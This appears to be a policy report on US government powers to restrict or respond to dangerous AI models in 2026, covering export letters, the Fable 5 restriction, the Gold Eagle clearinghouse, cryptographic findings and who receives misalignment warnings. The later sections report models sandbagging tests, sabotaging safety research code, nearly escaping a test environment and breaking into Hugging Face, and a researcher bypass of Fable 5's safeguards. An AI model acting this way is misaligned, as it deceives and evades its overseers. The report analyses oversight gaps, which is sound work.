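Commerce normally controls exports by publishing a rule about a type of technology. It can also tell a single company that it now needs a license, by sending what is called an "is informed" letter. The company gets no advance notice, and the letter can stay secret. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so few companies would ignore a letter while disputing its legality. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies in court.

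An export-control letter is the fastest binding way to restrict a model, but it covers only exports and releases to foreigners. Export rules also exempt software that its makers have already published widely, so a letter would probably come too late for an open model.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to making a company do something than to stopping it. Under it, the president can require companies to put government contracts first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. An order could probably give government testers priority for a developer's computing time. It is much less clear that the president could use the allocation power to take data center capacity away from a dangerous model.

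The same act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could make a similar demand, though most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

Emergency economic powers work best against a foreign product because they require a threat from abroad. Commerce used rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban Kaspersky's software in 2024, and it might ban a Chinese model with a hidden flaw in the same way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the act could also support limits on foreigners' use of an American model. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which supports the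 case for such limits. But the act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

If a developer misled customers about a model's safety, the Federal Trade Commission could ask a court to stop the practice. In 2021 it made a photo storage company, Everalbum, delete face recognition models built from customers' pictures. A case like that takes months or years, and the commission must show deception or unfairness, so it might be unable to act against a dangerous model that was honestly described.

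### Powers over computer systems

CISA's directives are much quicker. It issued its SolarWinds order at night and gave agencies until noon the next day to report that they had complied. A 2021 directive normally gave agencies two weeks to fix routine flaws that attackers were already exploiting. According to Horizon, Executive Order 14409 told CISA to use its directives to speed up civilian cyber defense.

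CISA's directives do not cover national security systems, which are mainly classified, military and intelligence networks. The NSA's director oversees those as National Manager. In January 2022 President Biden let the National Manager issue similar binding directives to the agencies that own the systems. President Trump rescinded two older policies on these systems in 2026, so the exact legal basis for the National Manager's directives may have changed.

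Neither agency can give orders to a bank or a water company, but some regulators can give orders to the companies they oversee. Three weeks after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration began issuing mandatory security directives to pipeline operators. The Energy Secretary can give emergency orders to electricity companies if the president declares a grid security emergency. In the earlier example of the infusion pump maker, the Food and Drug Administration could order a recall if the pumps themselves were likely to cause serious harm.

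Federal power to order cybersecurity fixes varies by sector. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. If a model learned to break into the control systems of both pipelines and waterworks, federal agencies could order pipeline operators to act, but most water utilities might receive only advice.

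### What no agency can order

Unless a court or Congress steps in, no federal agency has clear authority to order:

- a developer to delay or cancel a release to American customers
- a developer to retrain a model or strengthen its safeguards
- people who have downloaded an open model to delete it
- a software company to write a patch, or a business outside the regulated sectors to install one
- private researchers to keep a mathematical discovery secret
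- a developer to tell the public what government testers found

The president's classification rules cover only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule for nuclear weapons design, which also covers information developed privately. No similar statute covers a company's own discovery about encryption, although staff who hold security clearances or work on a classified contract may have agreed to separate limits on what they can disclose.

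The government can still ask for any of these things. In 2026 it got much of what it wanted by asking, partly because the companies knew about the powers it did have.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

No agency restricted Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, it had already decided to give only selected organizations access, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

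The government's response came from a few senior officials. Before the release, according to Horizon, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about their models' security. Bessent met the bank executives on the day of the announcement. He and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also joined meetings with Anthropic about how to respond. Wiles reportedly favored the voluntary approach that became the June executive order.

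Bessent had a legitimate claim to be involved, because the Treasury is the federal agency responsible for helping banks protect themselves. He was also concerned about a specific threat, to payment systems. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that advanced models had heightened banks' fears of an outage that would leave them unable to send money. Such fears give a Treasury secretary good reason to call the banks the same day.

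But the danger went well beyond banking, because hospitals and water utilities run much of the same software. Horizon's survey of agencies working on AI security has no entry for the Department of Health and Human Services or the Environmental Protection Agency. Bessent could gather people and press for action, but he had no power over the model. If Anthropic had chosen to sell it to everyone in April, he could only have asked the company to reconsider.

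### The export restriction of June 2026

Two months later the government did restrict a model. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use with safeguards to limit hacking. A US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relies on press reports here. The method reportedly exposed the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

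On June 12 Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent the letter. The text was not public until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

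The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services, but they call it unprecedented to restrict all foreigners worldwide for that reason.

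The main legal dispute is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a user's question. The user receives text, but not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

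Commerce could argue that a foreign competitor could acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the replies. This argument is weak, according to the essay in Harvard Law Review, because export rules on release to foreigners in the United States exclude the finished, machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

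Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained what someone needed to build a controlled item. The theory seems more promising for working attack code than for a recipe. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and mentioned no particular kind of answer.

Commerce lifted the restriction after 18 days, before any court had settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that neither model needed a license any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

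The letter's restriction on foreigners was a poor fit for the problem, because an American criminal could have used the reported bypass as easily as a foreign spy. It blocked American criminals too only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and so switched the models off for everyone. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the letter in full and kept serving every American customer. The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models for defense, and critical infrastructure operators began to regain access to Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

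The letter probably influenced other companies too. On June 26, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. It called this a short-term step. The developer was free to refuse, but it had just seen Commerce's letter take a competitor's models off the market.

Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a process would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which gives the company some reason to want it. The criticism of the June letter is still valid, because Commerce gave no warning and did not explain in the letter which military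 intelligence uses it feared.

### The Treasury clearinghouse

The Mythos response also left the Treasury with a permanent task. Executive Order 14409 directed it to create an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, because models can now find software flaws faster than people can sort and fix them. The clearinghouse is meant to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, check that the findings are real, and decide which patches should go out first. Patch order matters because attackers can study the first patch released and use what they learn against everyone who hasn't installed it.

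The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It serves both the government and the private sector, according to Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Gold Eagle* that it covers flaws across US critical infrastructure.

It is hard to tell whether the clearinghouse is really operating. It has a name and a launch date, but there is no public count of the flaws it has received or the patches it has sped up. In August, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown. They thought the program could still help organizations decide what to fix first, which would be useful even if it found no new flaws itself.

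Companies also have a reason not to report flaws. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports that a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank submitting its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. If somebody later exploits a flaw the bank submitted, the submission is evidence that the bank knew about it.

The clearinghouse would also be an attractive target, because a ranked list of unpatched flaws is close to a set of instructions for breaking in. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) describes bank regulators answering questions from Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. Companies will want to know how the Treasury protects what they send, whether or not that breach affected Gold Eagle.

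CISA would have been the more obvious host for Gold Eagle. It has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws for years, and it can order civilian agencies to install the patches, which the Treasury can't do. But CISA was short of staff, and the Treasury secretary had taken up the subject in April. Gold Eagle can't order a software maker to write a patch either, so its success will depend on companies finding it useful.

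### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the third case, patching a single program could not remove the danger. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

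| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 28 | Anthropic openly publishes two earlier cryptographic attacks found with Mythos Preview |
| October–November | Anthropic and then Google reportedly pause AI cryptography research at the NSA's request; OpenAI does so too |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes an unrelated, theoretical attack on newer encryption standards |
| December 2 | The NSA tells operators of national security systems to move to new encryption faster; three agencies issue a joint statement; eight technology companies support the move |
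| December 3 | NIST issues a short statement; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms the discovery |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that their researchers made the findings |

In their statement, the companies said they told "the US government" but did not name an agency. The NSA was most likely the first agency told, or at least the one that took charge, because it asked the laboratories to pause their research and its December 2 notice was the government's most detailed public response. The statement does not rule out an earlier call to CAISI or the White House.

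In that notice, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these newer methods because they rest on different mathematics. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the accompanying guidance also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use, some widely used on websites. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points out that the agency's standard for these systems already included a January 1 deadline.

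Banks and hospitals use the same kinds of encryption, but the notice was not addressed to them. They had a reassuring joint statement that the NSA and two other agencies issued the same day. The statement placed the work under Executive Order 14412, which President Trump had signed in June to speed up the switch to new encryption. The Treasury had used that order to start its own task force for the financial sector, according to its *Treasury Announces the Quantum-Readiness Task Force*.

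The alarm and the reassurance of December 2 are compatible. Replacing encryption across a large organization takes years, so it makes sense to start quickly even if nobody can exploit a weakness yet. Spies can also copy encrypted data now and read it once they have a better attack. But many people heard both messages on the same day and did not know which to believe. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat and the price of bitcoin plunged. Anthropic's unrelated paper two days earlier had made the confusion worse.

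For two days, a British official had given the public a clearer account of an American discovery than most American agencies had. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms currently in use. It was separate from Anthropic's published paper. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

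NIST, the standards writer, was the quietest of those agencies. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticizes its statement for naming no algorithms and not appearing on its home page or news pages, though the statement did promise a faster timetable for retiring older standards. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government in such cases, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. Outsiders had to guess because there was so little official detail. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a report that P-256, a very common encryption method, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

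There was good reason to say little, because naming the algorithm would tell other laboratories where to look, and the companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The extra secrecy in December is easier to defend because those weaknesses, unlike the July attacks, affected cryptography in use, but this doesn't explain why the agencies failed to agree on a single public message.

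### The NSA's proposed research rules

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that the NSA has sent AI companies proposed rules for AI-powered cryptography research. People doing sensitive work would need US security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

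The NSA's authority over national security systems doesn't obviously extend to a private company's mathematical research. Commerce might restrict what the company shares with foreign employees, but published research is generally outside export controls. The government could write restrictions into contracts or keep asking companies to pause work. Reuters' sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all done so at the NSA's request.

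Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to take these decisions because encryption is a special case. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue anyway and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

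Those numbers are a reason to avoid a long pause. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. If competitors are 90 days behind, halting American research cannot provide enough time for a change that takes years, and it stops the people most likely to find the next weakness in time to warn anyone. The case for withholding the methods already found is much stronger, since publishing them would reveal an attack that others might take months to discover. The NSA could get most of the benefit if results were kept secret and it saw them first, without stopping the research.

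### How the government chose who responded

In April the Treasury took a leading part mostly because its secretary was alarmed and had access to the president's senior staff. His legal duty to help banks explains the first meeting better than it explains his later role in testing models. In June Commerce acted because it had, at least on its own reading of the law, the only power that could bind a developer overnight. Expertise had less visible influence. CAISI, which is in the same department, tests models for this kind of bypass, but the public accounts do not mention it checking the claim before Lutnick signed the letter. In December the NSA was the natural choice on expertise, and it had legal authority over the systems its notice addressed, but none that clearly covered the laboratories.

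The choice of agency affected the remedy, because each agency used the tools it had. The Treasury gathered bankers, Commerce required an export license, and the NSA asked for secrecy. If the company that complained about Fable 5 in June had taken its evidence to CAISI, the first step might have been a test and a private request to fix the safeguards.

A defender of the administration could reply that improvisation worked. No major attack is publicly known to have resulted from any of the three findings. Bessent met the banks within hours, and Commerce reversed its order in 18 days, far faster than most regulators undo a mistake. A law written in 2025 would probably have put another agency in charge of Mythos, since few people then expected the Treasury to matter. Senior officials who can choose an agency when a problem arises can also adapt to dangers that lawmakers did not foresee.

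The speed of these improvised responses is an advantage, and any permanent system should keep it. The good outcomes are weaker evidence for improvising, because all three cases involved Anthropic, which limited its own model in April, went further than the June letter required and reported the weaknesses it helped find. All three also concerned computer security, where the government already had the NSA's experts and a working relationship with the companies. Improvising might go badly with a developer that refused to cooperate, or with an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

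The June case also shows that officials can act quickly and still pick a poor remedy. Suppose the developer in the earlier virus example decided to sell its model anyway. Commerce could send another letter the same day, and the developer could comply by blocking foreigners while still selling to Americans.

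## Who receives a warning of misalignment since the 2025 change of mandates

A misalignment warning is about what a model might do by itself, whereas Mythos, Fable 5 and the cryptographic weaknesses caused alarm because of what people could do with a model. Federal officials have much less guidance for handling a misalignment warning. CAISI, the NSA and CISA have invited some of these warnings since October 2026, but no public federal document requires any agency to act on them, and the mandates written in 2025 barely mention misalignment.

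### What the mandates name

| Document | Dangers named | Deception, loss of control or sabotage by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; models that evade human control | Deception and evasion of control, explicitly |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Similar weapons; cyberattacks; models that act maliciously by themselves | Partly, as autonomous malicious behavior |
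| Executive order, January 2025 | Ideological bias | No |
| Commerce statement, June 2025 | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Only covert behavior in adversaries' AI |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons, including explosives; new security vulnerabilities | Not as a danger, but it recommends research on control |
| Key practices, October 2026 | Uninstructed actions by agents | Loss of control throughout |

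President Biden's 2023 order applied to models that posed a serious risk to security, such as those that permitted "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The largest developers had to send the Commerce Department their safety results, including those from any tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers.

Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute two days after the order. In its 2024 strategy, the institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety. That goal was broad enough to include misalignment, but most of the institute's specific assignments were about weapons and hacking. NIST announced the TRAINS task force that November and did not list deception among its subjects.

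President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) cited in its charter for a hearing on the AI Action Plan. In it, he set a goal of American dominance in AI and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order.

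The Department of Commerce announced the institute's new name, CAISI, and its new mandate in June, in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The department told CAISI to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also asked CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. American models can also behave covertly, even if no foreign government has tampered with them.

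CAISI could study deception without breaking its instructions, because the words "such as" leave the list open. The word "demonstrable" offers less support for that work, because testers can demonstrate very little when a model hides an ability.

People disagreed at the time about how much had changed. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the center as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a greater focus on AI's commercial potential, alongside continued safety testing.

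The White House said more about how models behave in the plan it issued that July, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes models hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and resistance to hostile inputs. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and researchers usually use "control" to mean keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

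LawAI, a legal research group, said it was particularly excited about these passages and about the plan's tests for national security risks. In Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, several safety advocates who had expected worse praised parts of the plan. AEI's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), from a conservative think tank, listed interpretability and model behavior among the plan's gaps. Interpretability has its own section in the plan, so that criticism is fairer about behavior. The White House did not ask any agency to deal with a model that deceives its developer.

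The incident response passage covers AI systems that fail and disrupt critical services. It recommends changing CISA's response playbooks so that agencies' chief information security officers consult CAISI. A nearby passage calls for Homeland Security to set up a center for sharing AI threat information. CAISI would advise on an incident inside a federal agency, but most misalignment warnings are likely to start at an AI developer.

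### A model that hides its abilities

An outside evaluator testing an unreleased model's hacking skills might notice from the model's written reasoning that it is failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, reported a mild case in December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove its arithmetic skills.

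The evaluator would warn the developer of the misalignment, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent it from telling anyone else. The developer could then pass the warning to CAISI, with which it may already have a testing agreement. The NSA would have the most practical use for the warning, because a model that fails the classified hacking benchmark on purpose could avoid becoming a covered frontier model.

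It is unclear whether sandbagging, which means failing a test on purpose, is a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA define it. Sandbagging undermines human oversight, but a developer could argue that a wrong answer isn't a significant action.

Under Biden's 2023 order, a large developer would probably have had to include this finding in the test results it sent to Commerce. Today no federal agency must receive or respond to it. The developer may have to tell California if the deception materially increases a catastrophic risk. Otherwise it could release the model, and officials would plan their defenses around a score that was too low.

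### A model that sabotages its developer's research

Suppose a developer has a model write code for its safety research and finds that the model has been inserting subtle errors. Anthropic reported experimental evidence in November 2025 that this can happen. In 12% of attempts, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage a tool for detecting such cheating.

If the sabotage is significant, it is a control incident, because nobody asked for it and it weakens human oversight. The developer could report it to any of the three agencies. But the FBI would have little to investigate, because the model had permission to use the systems and the victim is also the operator. CISA's specialists can trace an intruder through a network, which is a different task from working out whether a model has spoiled six months of research.

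CAISI has the most relevant skills, but it would need the model, the altered code and the developer's records, which the developer could refuse to provide. California has more leverage because it requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of an internally used model getting around oversight. Developers' regular summaries to the state's emergency office might also show some sign of the problem within a few months.

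No federal agency has to follow up unless the government uses the model. If the developer does nothing either, it may keep using the spoiled research to decide whether its next models are safe. The errors could then affect every later test that relies on that research, including tests whose results the developer shares with CAISI.

### An agent that nearly leaves its test environment

If an agent in a hacking test finds a route to the internet and only a firewall rule added the day before stops it, the developer can report the near-miss to the three agencies.

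The agencies' recommendations are all voluntary, and they call for the developer's own people to act. The key practices advise developers to build ways to stop an agent quickly and to verify their containment before restarting it. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives personally involved in decisions to pause or resume a project, after hearing the risks. They also warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agent.

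If nobody acts, the next AI agent may find the same route after someone has removed the rule. Other developers may have the same weakness, particularly if they use similar test software. An agency that received near-misses from several developers could notice a pattern that no single developer could see, but no public document gives any agency that job. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon described plans for federal guidance on responding to AI misuse and malfunctions, but the guidance would cover only incidents that cause harm.

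### An employee who reports that a known problem is being ignored

Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account from the *New York Times* in a letter to OpenAI on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

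OpenAI has since built new monitors. On the day of the Democrats' letter, it said that these had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events. An incident is easier to detect with a monitor built afterward, but the result still suggests that the employees had noticed something the company could have fixed.

An employee whose managers won't listen could write to CAISI, Congress, California's attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission can demand documents, though it usually looks at whether a company has treated consumers deceptively or unfairly. None of these bodies has to follow up on a tip, and the employee may lose their job for sending one.

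Federal law offers little protection to employees who report misalignment. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, an employee who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company misled its investors has some protection, but it is usually not illegal for a model to deceive its testers.

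In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

California's frontier AI law protects some employees, but only if they report a danger that reaches the law's catastrophic threshold or a violation of the law itself, such as a developer ignoring its own published safety framework. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose work includes assessing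 or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same problem may not qualify.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a similar amendment to the annual defense bill that would also cover contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The amendment would suit the OpenAI case fairly well, since people who knew that nobody was properly watching a powerful hacking agent could have described the danger long before they could name a law the company was breaking.

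### Whether these warnings have an owner

An agency owns a warning if it must examine the warning, decide what to do and answer for the result. By that standard, the AI Safety Institute came close to owning some of these warnings in late 2024. Biden's memorandum made it answerable to the president for following up dangerous test results with developers, although it could not order a fix. President Trump did not repeal the memorandum until June 2026, so the institute kept these duties on paper for a year after it was renamed CAISI, though there is no public evidence of how seriously anyone took them.

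The documents mostly support the view that the 2025 change left no agency responsible for misalignment warnings until they turned into cyber incidents. Commerce gave CAISI a list of dangers that omitted deception by American models, and the June 2026 order set up a test for hacking ability only. The first federal guidance on agents acting without instructions came in October 2026, after agents from several companies had already broken into real organizations. Before then, a developer with a deceptive model had no obvious federal agency to notify unless the model had hacked somebody.

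The other view is that CAISI continued the AI Safety Institute's work under security headings. It kept the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued to expand TRAINS. In December 2025 its staff published examples of models cheating on hacking and coding tests, for instance by looking up the answers online. Such cheating is close to the center of the misalignment problem. The word "security" need not exclude this work. Britain's own AI Safety Institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI after it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

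CAISI probably never needed a president's permission to address deceptive model output. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which is still in force, allows NIST to develop standards and guidance for trustworthy AI, and this authority is broad enough to cover deception.

CAISI continued the work but no longer had to, so it can stop without telling anyone. Outsiders cannot check how much of its testing looks for deception because it has stopped publishing its test reports. If CAISI still had to report to the president each year, Congress could at least ask whether it had submitted the report.

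The October key practices returned the term "loss of control" to a federal document. They also gave developers three agencies to notify, but receiving a report involves much less than being responsible for dealing with the problem. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, made a related point at the May workshop. According to the abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, he argued that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so risk building mechanisms that suit none of the three well.

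In aviation, two agencies successfully split the two jobs. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near-misses from pilots and others. It removes the names, looks for patterns and issues alerts, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, and it usually waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. For AI agents, the government now has three offices that could fill NASA's role but no clear equivalent of the FAA. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, who compared AI with aviation and cybersecurity at the same workshop, recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

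With three recipients, each can also more easily assume that another is handling a report. The White House may add a fourth, its Super Intelligence Force, which has demanded prompt reports of incidents. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) identifies Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as the force's leader. An intelligence director can bring agencies together, but his office has no particular expertise in why a model deceives people.

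In the defense act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must plan how the military should adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. It would be a sensible place to plan for a military model that resists its operators, but the law gives it no role in handling a private developer's warning.

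### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Private evaluators do some of what a federal agency would do if one were in charge. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access. Nolan reports that critics considered the time and access inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made longer-lasting arrangements.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set scope of work. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

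An evaluator inside the company is better placed than any federal office to catch three of the four warnings. It can read a model's reasoning, compare the model's code with the request, and see the logs of a failed escape. It may also hear from employees who don't trust their managers. In the key practices, the federal agencies advise developers to work with independent external auditors and evaluators.

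Johnson describes criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits. Critics ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. That is a reasonable question for a break-in, because an incident response firm is better at establishing how an agent got into a server. But it has much less experience working out whether the agent was hiding something from its testers. The Hugging Face case needed both kinds of expertise.

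The evaluators are less independent than a federal investigator would be, because they need the company's agreement, which it can narrow or decline to renew. No public federal rule requires evaluators to tell the government what they find. If METR discovered that a model was sabotaging research, officials might learn of it from the published report, after any redactions, unless the developer had told them first.

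The developer also needs someone on staff to deal with what the evaluators find. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a company spokesperson denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Those areas don't include deception. But a short statement to a reporter is weak evidence of how a company organizes its work, and the head of safety may well handle warnings about deception directly.

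### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no specifics. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such information, since it could help an intruder.

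The three researchers dispute this account and deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

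According to Constantin, the dismissals reportedly followed a check of the researchers' personal phones, where OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Disappearing messages would help conceal a leak, but many people in AI and computer security also use them out of habit, so the setting alone is weak evidence of what was in the chats.

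Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. OpenAI could have found a real violation and been stricter about it because the researchers were inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what information the researchers shared and with whom. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain this by November 13. They also asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to keep its most capable models paused until there is independent oversight.

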